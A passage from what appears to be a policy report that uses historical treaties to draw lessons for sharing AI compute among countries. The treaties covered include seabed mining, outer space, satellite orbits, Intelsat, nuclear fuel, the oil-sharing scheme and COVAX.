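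The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the conference adopted in 1982, declared the minerals "the common heritage of mankind" and put a new body, the International Seabed Authority, in charge of them. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would let it mine one and reserve the other for a developing country or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment on the open market, the miner had to sell it the technology on fair commercial terms. Member governments had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans. On paper, states with no mining industry gained a site, the technology and much of the money, which is more than most proposals for sharing compute would give them.

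A large majority of states supported these terms, but the states with the technology did not. In April 1982, 130 states voted for the convention, four voted against it, including the United States, and 17 abstained, including Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration objected particularly to the compulsory sale of technology. The convention needed 60 ratifications to take effect and did not reach that number until November 1993. Almost all came from developing countries, which then faced the prospect of an Authority without miners or funding.

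In July 1994, a few months before the convention took effect, governments rewrote the mining rules. Companies no longer had to sell technology to the Enterprise, and member states no longer had to pay for its first mine. The Enterprise had to start with joint ventures on ordinary commercial terms. Governments also dropped production limits that would have protected countries mining the same metals on land, and they guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council if it joined. Most industrial countries then ratified the convention. The United States obtained most of what it had asked for but still has not ratified.

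The rewrite kept the reserved sites, and a few small states have used them. Companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga applied for exploration rights in 2008 and received 15-year contracts in 2011 and 2012. But Nauru's company is a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose chairman spoke for Nauru at the Authority's meetings in 2019. Nauru has a right that is useful to a foreign company, and may one day earn money from it, but it has not gained a mining industry.

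In June 2021 Nauru used a provision in the 1994 rules to give the Authority two years to finish its regulations for commercial mining. After that, the Authority has to consider applications even without them. The Authority's 47 African members objected, partly because seabed minerals could hurt African countries that mine on land. The deadline passed in July 2023 without agreement on the regulations. The Authority has approved more than two dozen exploration contracts, but no commercial mine.

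The United States is now starting to bypass the Authority. A 1980 American law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license companies to explore and mine in international waters. In 2026 NOAA certified an exploration application from The Metals Company's American subsidiary. This was the first such certification since President Trump took office, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The Center is suing NOAA and accuses it of withholding environmental studies from the public. A second company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., cleared an earlier stage of the process in June, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026). The Metals Company expects decisions on its exploration licence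 and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

Nauru's position depends on the rule that a company must have a member state as its sponsor to get a contract from the Authority. A company with an American licence would not need Nauru. The United States, the largest economy, stayed outside the treaty, and forty years later it can still offer miners an alternative.

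In both compute and seabed mining, a few companies have the technology and most governments want a share of what it produces. Most of the differences make compute harder to share. Private companies own the chips and keep them in countries whose governments can protect them, whereas nobody owned the mineral nodules on the seabed. Delay also does more harm with compute, because chips go out of date, while the nodules are still there after four decades of argument.

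### The Moon and outer space

When governments signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, only the Soviet Union, the United States and France had launched satellites on their own rockets, and only the first two had sent people into space. The treaty makes space "free for exploration and use by all States" and forbids any country to claim sovereignty over the Moon or any other part of it. It also calls for the use of space to benefit all countries, but does not require countries to launch each other's satellites or share equipment.

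More than 110 states have joined the Outer Space Treaty, including every country that can launch people. The leading space powers gave up little by joining. The timing also helped, because neither superpower knew which of them would reach the Moon first. Each could accept a ban on claiming territory there because the ban would protect it if the other arrived first. This fits the previous section's argument that rivals agree more easily before they know who will win.

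The treaty has kept space legally open, and countries without rockets have reached it by paying for launches. Kenya's first operational Earth-observation satellite went up on a SpaceX rocket in 2023. The treaty gave Kenya the right to have a satellite, but Kenya depended on a commercial supplier to launch it.

Governments tried to go further with the Moon Agreement of 1979. It describes the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, as the seabed convention later did for minerals. Parties commit to setting up an international system for managing these resources once mining is "about to become feasible", and to sharing the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries. The superpowers let the UN General Assembly adopt the text without a vote, but neither ratified it. China, the only other country that now launches its own crews, hasn't ratified it either. The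 agreement has 17 parties, down from 18 before Saudi Arabia left in 2024.

Countries interested in mining the Moon have since made their own rules. A 2015 American law lets citizens own the resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that treat extraction as compatible with the Outer Space Treaty, were signed by the United States and seven partners in 2020 and now have more than fifty signatories. Some of these countries may gain access to the Moon through American missions, but none has a right to a share of what others mine.

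The 1967 Outer Space Treaty and the 1979 Moon Agreement differed in both timing and terms, so their different outcomes don't show that 1979 was too late. The United States had landed on the Moon by then and had less reason to insure itself against a Soviet victory. But the Moon Agreement also required much more of its parties, and a promise to share the proceeds of mining would probably have met resistance in 1967 too.

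A compute treaty modelled on the Outer Space Treaty would forbid governments from stopping other countries buying or building AI data centres. Such a promise would require a much bigger sacrifice now than its equivalent did in 1967, because the United States would have to give up export controls it already uses. Governments would find it easier to sign a treaty like the Moon Agreement, in which they promise to negotiate the sharing rules later. But if the leading AI states stayed out, the others would have no chips to share when those negotiations began.

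### Positions for satellites

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stay at one point in the sky. This geostationary orbit is valuable because an antenna on the ground can point at the satellite without moving to follow it. Satellites that are too close together interfere with one another if they use the same frequencies, which limits the number of useful positions.

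The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps the register of satellite positions and radio frequencies. Under its ordinary procedure, a government files its plans, and later applicants must avoid interfering with the systems already filed. Developing countries feared that the best positions would be gone by the time they could afford satellites.

In December 1976 eight countries on the equator (Brazil, Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire) declared in Bogotá that each owned the stretch of geostationary orbit above its territory. They argued that these stretches were natural resources and not part of outer space. They wanted the parts above the high seas to be a common heritage under collective control. Other countries rejected the claim as a breach of the Outer Space Treaty, and the eight largely abandoned it.

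The claimants could not enforce their declaration, since none of them could remove a satellite that a superpower had put above it. Indonesia had taken a more practical route by buying a satellite from an American company, and an American rocket had launched it five months before the declaration. Half a century later, Indonesia and Brazil are the only two of the eight that have had their own communications satellites in geostationary orbit.

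Developing countries did better inside ITU. In 1988 its members agreed on a plan that reserves at least one geostationary position, with a set of frequencies, for every country. A country keeps its reserved position even if it leaves it empty, whereas a position obtained by ordinary filing lapses if no satellite arrives within a set period. The reserved positions remain, but in 2007 members had to revise the plan's technical details because they assumed larger ground antennas than operators by then needed.

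Countries have probably used only a small share of the reserved positions, though an exact figure would require a detailed check of ITU's files. Well under half of ITU's 194 members have ever had their own communications satellite in geostationary orbit, and many of those satellites occupy positions obtained by ordinary filing. A geostationary satellite usually costs a few hundred million dollars to build and launch. A country that cannot afford one can keep its reserved position for later use, but the position provides no communications service in the meantime.

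A country without a satellite can still benefit from an orbital position by trading the right to use it. Uruguay let Venezuela put a satellite in a position Uruguay had registered, in return for 10% of the satellite's capacity. The satellite was launched in 2008 and failed in 2020, which ended Uruguay's share. In the late 1980s Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with about 100,000 people, filed for 16 positions under the ordinary procedure. After established operators objected, it kept a handful and rented some of them out.

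Like a reserved satellite position, a national allowance for importing chips, such as the one in the abandoned American diffusion rule, would come without the money to buy them or a seller willing to supply them. If the rules allowed governments to trade allowances, a poor country might follow Uruguay's example and exchange its allowance for a tenth of a neighbour's data centre.

Technology has also moved part of the competition to much lower orbits, where SpaceX's Starlink network uses thousands of satellites and the ITU has no reserved positions for latecomers. If an agreement reserved a particular kind of chip, technology could similarly shift competition to other kinds.

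### Intelsat

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, is the closest of these precedents to a compute pool, because its members owned and ran working machines. When governments founded it in August 1964, only the United States had launched a satellite that kept pace with the Earth's rotation. The other members brought money, ground stations and customers.

The founding agreement, published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), was intended to give all states access to the system and allowed those that wished to invest in it. Members expected to spend $200 million, about $2 billion in today's money, and each paid a fixed percentage, or quota. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The ten largest quotas among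 the 19 founding members added up to about 95%. Ireland's 0.35% would have cost it $700,000.

#### American control under the first agreement

Each member's votes equalled its quota. Major decisions, such as the choice of satellites or the price of using them, needed the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus at least 12.5 points from others. The United States could therefore block any decision, but it needed partners to pass a major one. Britain and France together had enough votes, but France and West Germany together fell 0.3 points short.

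The founders also limited how far newcomers could dilute American control. Countries that joined later could have at most 17% between them, and every existing quota would shrink in proportion, so the United States would keep at least 50.6%. An American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), held the American share and managed the system for everyone. Members could use inventions from the jointly funded work without paying royalties, but not those relating to rockets.

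The terms were hard, but the partners soon received a service. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, began commercial operation in mid-1965. It could carry 240 telephone calls at once, and at first only five countries could use it. In a booklet for its fifteenth anniversary, COMSAT (1978) reported that by the start of 1978 about 120 countries and territories used the system full-time and more than 100 countries had joined. The price of a call from New York to London had fallen from $12 to $5 or less, a drop of about 80% in real terms, since prices overall had roughly doubled. COMSAT had an interest in praising its own work, and better undersea cables probably helped lower the price, but most of the new users had a service they could not have built alone.

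#### The renegotiation

The first agreement was explicitly temporary. Its governing committee had to recommend permanent terms by January 1969, the United States then had to call a conference within three months, and members aimed to have a new agreement in force by January 1970. The new agreement took effect in February 1973, more than three years late. Nobody lost service, because the old agreement stayed in force until the new one replaced it.

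The main change tied ownership to use. Under the permanent agreement, set out in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), a member that accounted for 3% of satellite use would own 3% of the system and pay 3% of its capital costs. Even a member that used nothing had to hold a small minimum share. Shares changed as use changed, so members did not have to negotiate new quotas whenever one country's traffic grew.

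No member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, whatever share of Intelsat it owned. Any excess votes went equally to the other members. The United States also lost the power to block decisions alone, because the board could approve a proposal if all but three of its members supported it. A group of at least five small countries from one region could claim a seat, however little they owned. COMSAT remained the manager only until Intelsat's own staff could take over.

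Kuwait objected that basing ownership shares in the Intelsat satellite system on use would favour rich countries. Its delegates warned in *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) that fewer than ten countries would own more than two thirds of the system and govern its policies. The concern was reasonable, but ownership spread out over time. By 2001 the ten largest owners held 53.6%, and India's former state carrier was the second largest.

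Access did not depend on ownership. Intelsat could serve countries that had not joined, and it had to charge every applicant the same rate for the same type of service. For a poor country with little traffic, this pricing rule probably mattered more than its votes.

The United States accepted these terms even though it could have kept the temporary ones indefinitely. The permanent agreement needed the approval of members with two thirds of the old quotas, and the United States still held more than half. It probably gave way because it wanted a single worldwide system, and dissatisfied partners could have stopped sending traffic or built regional systems. The Soviet Union created its own organisation, Intersputnik, with eight allies in November 1971. Europe developed an independent launcher, Ariane, partly because the United States had agreed to launch a Franco-German satellite only if its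 owners did not use it commercially.

#### Sale to private investors

Intelsat lost its protected position once other companies could run global satellites. Governments had created Intelsat as a monopoly because a worldwide system was risky and expensive, Hecker (2005) explains in *Telecommunications*, testimony to the US Congress. President Reagan decided in 1984 that competition was in the American national interest. PanAmSat, the first private rival, began launching satellites in 1988, and optical-fibre cables soon took traffic too. The rivals complained that Intelsat often paid no tax and had immunity from lawsuits.

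By 1996 COMSAT's share had fallen to 19%, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO's *Telecommunications* reported that many members believed the duty to serve everyone at equal prices was making it harder for Intelsat to compete. They also thought that decisions among so many governments took too long. A U.S. Senate report noted that most of Intelsat already belonged to telecommunications companies that governments had at least partly privatised or had promised to privatise. In 1999 members decided to turn Intelsat into a company.

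Congress then added pressure with a law of March 2000 that made Intelsat's licences to serve the American market depend on how it privatised. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004) records that the European Commission questioned whether the law was compatible with American trade commitments, though no formal dispute followed. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a company in Bermuda, and the members received shares in proportion to their investments.

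| Stage | American share | Other large owners | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary agreement, 1964 | 61% | Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each | Her Majesty's Stationery Office |
| Permanent agreement, from 1973 | In line with use, with at most 40% of board votes | In line with use | United Nations |
| 1996 | 19% | Smaller than the American share | GAO |
| Privatisation, July 2001 | 21.8% | India's former state carrier 5.4%, France Telecom 4.2%, Norway's Telenor 4.1% | GAO |
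| Sale, January 2005 | None | Four private investors owned the whole company | Hecker |

The members at least owned shares they could sell. Investors paid about $3 billion for the company's shares, so a 5.4% stake would have been worth about $160 million. Countries that had only rented capacity received no such payment. Intelsat now belongs to SES, a satellite company based in Luxembourg. A small intergovernmental body with 149 member states still oversees Intelsat's public-service duties.

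Most countries can now choose among several satellite operators and cables. GAO found in 2004 that Intelsat was still the only satellite provider serving some countries with too little traffic to attract a rival. Those countries benefited more from Intelsat's continuing duty to serve them than from competition.

#### How far compute resembles satellites

AI chips and satellites are both expensive machines that need regular replacement, and the United States led in both. A compute pool could copy several of Intelsat's rules. It could tie each member's costs to its share of computing time, limit the largest member's votes and charge all users the same rate.

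Ownership in proportion to use would work less well in a shortage. Intelsat's capacity grew quickly, from 240 calls on its first satellite to 6,000 on its satellites of the late 1970s, so a country's use was a fair guide to its demand. If a compute pool had too few chips, use would partly reflect which members had been allowed to run their work. A member that got little computing time one year would own less the next, and could then find it harder to get more time. The pool would need a separate rule for dividing time when demand exceeded capacity.

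The United States also needed partners for satellites in a way that it does not for AI. A transatlantic call has to end in another country, so a satellite system without foreign ground stations would have earned almost nothing from international calls. An American data centre, however, can make money from American customers alone. Intelsat was also much cheaper, as its founders' whole budget, in today's money, was about a fifteenth of the estimated cost of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site.

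### Signatures and access

The number of countries in a treaty is a poor guide to how much access they received.

| Agreement | Members | What states without the technology received |
|---|---|---|
| Law of the sea convention, 1982 | 171 states and the EU | Exploration contracts for a few of them, but no income from commercial mining |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | More than 110 states | A right to operate satellites if they can pay for them |
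| Moon Agreement, 1979 | 17 states | A promise of future sharing |
| ITU plan of 1988 | All ITU members | A position in orbit, but no satellite |
| Intelsat, 1964 and 1971 | More than 100 states by 1977 | Satellite service at the same rates as other users |

Intelsat gave its members the most useful access, although its first agreement was the least equal. Its founders signed about ten months before commercial service began, when engineers already knew roughly what the system would do and how much it would cost. The seabed and Moon negotiators were dividing the proceeds of industries that did not yet exist. They could write generous terms because nobody had to deliver anything soon, and the states with the technology could refuse them without losing anything they already had.

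The treaties are only partly to blame for this. Metal prices fell in the 1980s, and many governments now oppose seabed mining because it could harm marine life. Companies might not have mined the seabed by now under any rules, and no one has mined the Moon either. These cases show that generous early terms did not last or did not attract the leading countries, but not how much access a better treaty would have secured.

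The treaties also give conflicting evidence on whether weaker states should negotiate early. Developing countries had better seabed terms in 1982 than in 1994, but the 1982 terms were never put into practice. Smaller members of Intelsat gained by waiting. The United States had less control after 1973 than in 1964, and by then the smaller members' traffic had grown and they were better able to build their own systems. The five largest American companies' share of computing power has been rising, so a middle power cannot assume that waiting will help it too. It would have more reason to expect better terms later if its own capacity, or its role in supplying the chip industry, was growing faster than that of the leading AI states.

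Compute today is closer to satellites in 1964 than to the seabed in 1982, because the machines exist and owners could deliver capacity within months of signing. A government could ask for some working capacity at the start, even on unequal terms, and a fixed date to renegotiate the rest. Intelsat's partners got both, but they had telephone traffic that the United States needed. A country with nothing comparable to offer would find both much harder to get.

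## What nuclear fuel, oil and vaccine agreements show about timing

When governments negotiated over enriched uranium, crude oil and Covid-19 vaccines, a few states or companies already controlled the supply, as they do with AI chips today. Some countries seeking access could offer money, territory or restraint in return, while others could do little more than appeal to fairness. What each country received depended partly on what it could offer and partly on who physically held the goods when a crisis came.

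### From international ownership to separate deals

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, or with plants that could make the material inside them. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of a government report that recommended putting all such materials and plants under an international body. Bernard Baruch, a financier who advised presidents, took a modified version to the United Nations in June. Under his plan, a new authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mines to enrichment. Enrichment raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that splits easily, slightly for power stations and greatly for bombs. The United States would give up its bombs only after the whole system was working.

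The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan and proposed banning the bombs first, which the United States refused. Each wanted the other to give something up before it did. The Soviet government also had a good alternative to an agreement, since it was already working on a bomb, which it tested in August 1949. Under the plan, it would have had to stop that work while its rival was still armed. No country received any material or technology under the plan.

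By December 1953 Britain and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear bombs, so the United States could no longer keep the technology to itself. President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers put uranium into a bank for other countries to use peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to run such a scheme, but the plan for the bank failed. The US Congress preferred agreements with individual countries, which let the United States choose the recipients and impose its own inspections.

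Countries did receive supplies under those separate agreements. American firms and laboratories provided research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries, including Iran. The recipients had some leverage because the United States and the Soviet Union were competing for their friendship.

The supplier could also change its mind. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, even under existing agreements. Tarapur stayed open because France took over supplying its fuel in 1982. India would have been in much greater difficulty if the United States had still been the only seller.

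### The promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In return for states renouncing nuclear weapons, Article IV of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". These states had leverage because West Germany, Japan, Sweden and several others could probably have built a bomb within some years.

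Article IV does not set a quantity or a price, or oblige any particular country to sell. Still, around thirty countries now run nuclear power stations, so the promise had some value. After India's test, the main exporters agreed among themselves to be cautious about selling enrichment plants and the equipment for extracting plutonium. A member in good standing could usually buy a reactor and the fuel for it, but would have had trouble buying the means to make its own fuel. Most countries can likewise expect to get AI products much more readily than the technology behind them.

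The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally set to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent, in exchange for political commitments on disarmament and a stronger process for reviewing the treaty every five years. The states without nuclear weapons thereby gave up their only scheduled chance to withhold consent. Countries asked to limit AI development in return for compute could face the same choice, and would do better to keep the limits temporary while their access to compute is temporary.

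### Iran's share of a French enrichment plant

France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden founded the company Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium in southern France. Sweden soon left, and in 1975 Iran took over its 10% stake through a joint company with the French. The Shah also lent $1 billion towards construction. Iran would be able to buy a tenth of the output for the reactors it planned to build.

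This was an early deal on good terms. Iran had oil money when the project needed capital, and it signed four years before the plant opened. In February 1979, the year the plant opened, a revolution overthrew the Shah. The new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme, including the reactors that would have used the fuel, and stopped its payments to Eurodif. It later revived the programme and asked for its share of the uranium. France refused, and the two governments argued for years over the fuel contract and the loan.

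France and Iran settled at the end of 1991. France repaid about $1.6 billion, including interest, and Iran kept its shares but received no enriched uranium. The plant closed in 2012 without ever having supplied Iran.

Iran was partly responsible, because it had broken off the arrangement first. But the outcome shows the limits of owning part of a plant in another country. Iran's stake allowed it to recover its money after twelve years of dispute, but not to obtain uranium from the plant in France without French consent. A government that buys a tenth of a foreign data centre could likewise have a sound claim to compensation but no computing time.

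The dispute also created a problem for the suppliers. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home, and other governments spent two decades trying to stop the enrichment.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Iran's enrichment programme revived interest in a fuel bank. The bank was meant to assure countries that they could buy fuel, so that they would have less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. An IAEA committee on assured supply had met from 1980 to 1987 without reaching a consensus.

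In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a nuclear fuel bank if governments contributed another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan contributed the money. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan opened a building for it at a metallurgical plant in August 2017. French and Kazakh companies delivered the uranium in October and December 2019, thirteen years after Buffett's offer.

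The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one typical large reactor for about three years. The world has more than 400 reactors. A country can buy from the bank if it meets all of these conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, and it cannot get fuel from the market or another government.
- It has an inspection agreement in force that covers all its peaceful nuclear activities.
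- The IAEA has found no diversion of declared nuclear material, and its board is not considering any dispute over inspections in that country.

The buyer pays the market price in advance, and the IAEA uses the money to refill the store. The Director General can approve a sale that meets the conditions without a new political vote, so one hostile government can't delay it.

No country is known to have drawn on the bank. Russia has kept a separate reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, since 2010. The commercial market has worked well enough that neither reserve has mattered much. When some European power companies began to replace Russian fuel after 2022, they turned to other commercial suppliers. The bank may reassure governments just by existing, but it has not yet been tested.

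Several developing countries distrusted the idea because they feared that the sponsors would use it to press them to give up enrichment, and that they would still depend on a handful of suppliers. The Kazakh bank does not require countries to give up enrichment, though. The third condition also excludes the hardest cases. Iran's nuclear programme helped to inspire the bank, but Iran could not have used it because it had an inspection dispute before the IAEA's board that went unresolved for years. A compute reserve with similar rules would protect countries from commercial trouble and from disputes unrelated to AI, but not from disputes over their own AI projects.

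A bank also works better for uranium than for AI chips, because the uranium cylinders can stay in Kazakhstan for decades, while stored chips would be out of date for frontier training in about four years.

### How oil producers rewrote their contracts

In 1901 the Persian government gave the British investor William D'Arcy the right to look for oil in most of the country for 60 years, in exchange for cash, shares and 16% of the profits. Later concessions elsewhere in the Middle East were similar. The companies had the drilling technology, the tankers and the customers, and nobody knew how much oil there was.

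*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these oil concessions with the "sovereign AI" packages that companies now sell to governments. In Iran, the company that became BP responded to disputes over money and labour with new formulas for royalties. The formulas made compromise possible, but they also kept the argument focused on how to divide the proceeds rather than on who should control the oil. A government could face the same problem if a cloud company offered it a share of "capacity" and the company decided what "capacity" meant.

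The producing countries' bargaining position improved after the companies had drilled, as the theory of the obsolescing bargain predicts. Venezuela obtained about half of the profits in the 1940s, and Saudi Arabia did the same in 1950. But having wells already drilled did not guarantee a country control of its oil industry. When Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, the big companies refused to handle it and pumped more in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, and Iranian exports collapsed. After a coup backed by the United States and Britain in 1953, foreign companies returned to run the industry, though they now shared the profits equally with Iran.

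By the early 1970s buyers could no longer easily replace a large producer. Demand had risen, the United States had almost no spare production left, and the exporters were working together through OPEC. Libya acted first, in 1970, by cutting the output of Occidental Petroleum, which had few other sources of crude. Occidental accepted new terms, and other companies soon had to match them. Iraq, Kuwait and Venezuela nationalised their main oil industries within a few years. Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco, the American company that produced its oil, in stages up to 1980.

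The wells were immovable in both 1951 and 1970, but by 1970 the companies and their customers could less easily do without one country's oil. A state that hosts one data centre among hundreds is in a position closer to Iran's in 1951, and would need other hosts to act with it before it could demand much.

#### What ownership did not bring

Yew and colleagues point out that many producing countries still depended on foreign expertise after nationalisation. Oil companies had trained local workers to operate particular machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. New forms of contract in the 1970s gave governments more formal authority, but they could not use it until they had enough expertise to examine what the companies were doing.

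Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in AI. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, partly on its own tools, and a country that uses the commercial version of its software pays for a licence on each chip. At the listed starting price of $4,500 a year, a state with 100,000 chips would pay $450 million annually before any discount. They therefore suggest measuring how much technology a project transfers. Aramco has done something like this since nationalisation, with a score that rates suppliers on local training, research and salaries. For an AI project, a government could check whether its engineers can change the model, or move it to another company's chips, without the supplier's help.

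Some current deals are much vaguer about access to computing power than oil agreements were about royalties. In an announcement quoted by Yew and colleagues, OpenAI promised that the partners in a data centre in Norway would "work to provide priority access" to Norwegian start-ups and researchers. A court would have trouble enforcing that promise.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the comparison with oil. Oil companies came to buy a resource under the host's land, while AI companies come to sell. A state that took over its oil fields had decades of production ahead of it, but a state that seized a data centre would be left with ageing chips.

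### How oil importers agreed to share

In October 1973 Arab producers cut their oil output and stopped shipments to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries over support for Israel. At its worst, the disruption removed 4.3 million barrels a day, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2012), which importing countries founded in response. The embargoed countries did not run out of oil, because the international oil companies supplied them from elsewhere and spread the shortage among their customers. Governments disliked leaving such decisions to companies.

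Governments responded quickly to the oil embargo. Sixteen countries signed a treaty on 18 November 1974, thirteen months after the embargo began, and applied it provisionally from that day without waiting for their parliaments to ratify it. France and Norway had attended a conference in Washington that February but did not join the treaty, according to a note to the text in *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1975).

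The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1977) required each member to keep enough oil in reserve to last 60 days without net imports, later raised to 90. If the group as a whole lost 7% of its normal supply, every member had to cut consumption by 7%, and those with more than their share of the remaining oil had to pass some on. At a loss of 12%, the compulsory cut rose to 10%. If only one country faced a shortage, it had to absorb the first 7% itself before the others made up the rest.

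For example, if two countries that have agreed to share oil each import and use 50 units a day, and an embargo takes 10 of those units from one of them, the group loses 10% of its supply.

| | Embargoed country | Other country |
|---|---|---|
| Supply after the embargo | 40 | 50 |
| Permitted use after the 7% cut | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Taken from its own reserves | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Its right to the remaining supply | 45 | 45 |
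| Oil passed between them | Receives 5 | Gives 5 |

The embargoed country would have to reduce its use by 7% instead of 20%. It would pay the market price for the extra oil, because the treaty guaranteed only the volume.

The timetable made inaction difficult. Once the agency's staff reported a shortage, a committee and then the governing board had to meet within days. The measures would then take effect within 15 days unless the board voted by special majority to stop or delay them. A compute agreement could easily copy this rule, so that reluctant members would have to organise a vote against sharing.

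#### The sharing that never happened

Members have never used the compulsory sharing system. They did not start it even in 1978–79, when the Iranian revolution removed up to 5.6 million barrels a day from the market, more than the embargo had. In 1981 GAO found errors in the data, no comprehensive way to settle disputes over price, and a misleading picture of how much emergency oil members had. It also noted that the United States would have to send oil to other members in most disruptions, and would gain mainly if it was the target of an embargo again.

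The trigger was a large part of the problem. *IEA's Weakening System*, an article in the trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal, explains that a buyer who loses one supplier bids for oil from another. The price then rises everywhere and people use less, so the disruption is expensive for every country but may never show up as a 7% loss in any one of them. Similarly, in a compute shortage, cloud customers would probably see higher prices and longer queues well before anyone could show that a country had lost a given percentage of its chips.

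Governments turned to a looser arrangement that relies on political will, in which they agree case by case to sell some of their reserves. Two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the agency still declined to recommend a release, and Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* (1990) predicted that Japan and Germany would probably balk at sharing. Members did release oil the following January, as the Gulf War began. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, they have acted together six times: in 1991, in 2005 after hurricanes in the Gulf of Mexico, in 2011 during the Libyan civil war, twice in 2022, and in 2026.

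The 2026 release is the largest. War had nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, and on 11 March the agency's 32 members agreed unanimously to supply 400 million barrels, compared with 183 million in 2022 (Bloomberg, *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves*, 2026). Four days later, the IEA (2026) put the commitments at about 412 million barrels. Members in Asia and the Pacific would start releasing oil at once, and those in the Americas and Europe would start at the end of March.

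By mid-October members had released about 330 million barrels and planned to release another 100 million (Xinhua, 2026, *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*). The releases so far averaged roughly 1.5 million barrels a day over seven months, less than a tenth of what normally passes through the strait. Diesel had reached record prices in many countries, and members agreed to speed up the remaining releases and put diesel first (Abnett and Hansen, 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*). Members still had about 1.1 billion barrels of emergency stocks (Fitzgerald, 2026, *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks*).

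So the supply did arrive, though not through the procedure in the treaty. Members sold the oil on the world market, where any buyer could bid for it and no country was entitled to a set number of barrels. The system worked because governments had stored oil in advance and controlled the stocks. Compute can't be stored, so the nearest equivalent would be a duty to postpone less urgent work, such as training runs that can wait, and lend the chips to members facing a shortage.

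### Covid-19 vaccines in 2021

Gavi, the World Health Organization (WHO) and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine research, set up COVAX in the spring of 2020, before anyone had a working vaccine. It planned to invest in several candidates and divide doses of the successful ones among its members. Its target was two billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for about a fifth of each member's population. Of these, 1.3 billion would go to 92 poorer economies.

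The timing looked ideal because no government knew which vaccine would work, so even rich countries had a reason to pool their risk. But rich countries could also insure themselves by ordering from several companies at once. Britain ordered more than 350 million doses from seven developers for a population of 67 million. By mid-November 2020, governments and COVAX had reserved about 7.5 billion doses, just over half of them for high-income countries, which had 14% of the world's people. Many of those countries also joined COVAX, but few relied on it.

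COVAX had raised about $2.4 billion for poorer countries by the end of 2020, too late and too little to be near the front of the queue for vaccines. It was counting on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, for much of its early supply. The first doses reached Ghana in February 2021. In late March, as infections in India surged, the Indian government halted most exports. COVAX was 140 million doses short by the end of May, and its shipments from India did not resume until November.

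COVAX had a contract with the company, but the government could still block exports. Rich countries restricted exports too. In March 2021 Italy stopped 250,000 doses on their way to Australia, a friendly country that had paid for them. Similarly, customers with valid contracts lost service in June 2026 when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

COVAX delivered a little over 900 million doses in 2021, less than half of its target. Many came late in the year as donations from countries that had ordered too much, and some were close to their expiry date. In December alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly because they would soon expire. Fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of the year. By the time it closed in 2023, COVAX had delivered nearly two billion doses, about as many as it had promised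 for 2021.

A promise to supply vaccines or access to AI is worth much less if it specifies a quantity but no delivery date. People died because vaccines arrived late. A country that gets this year's AI models two years from now will have a useful tool, but its competitors will have newer models.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

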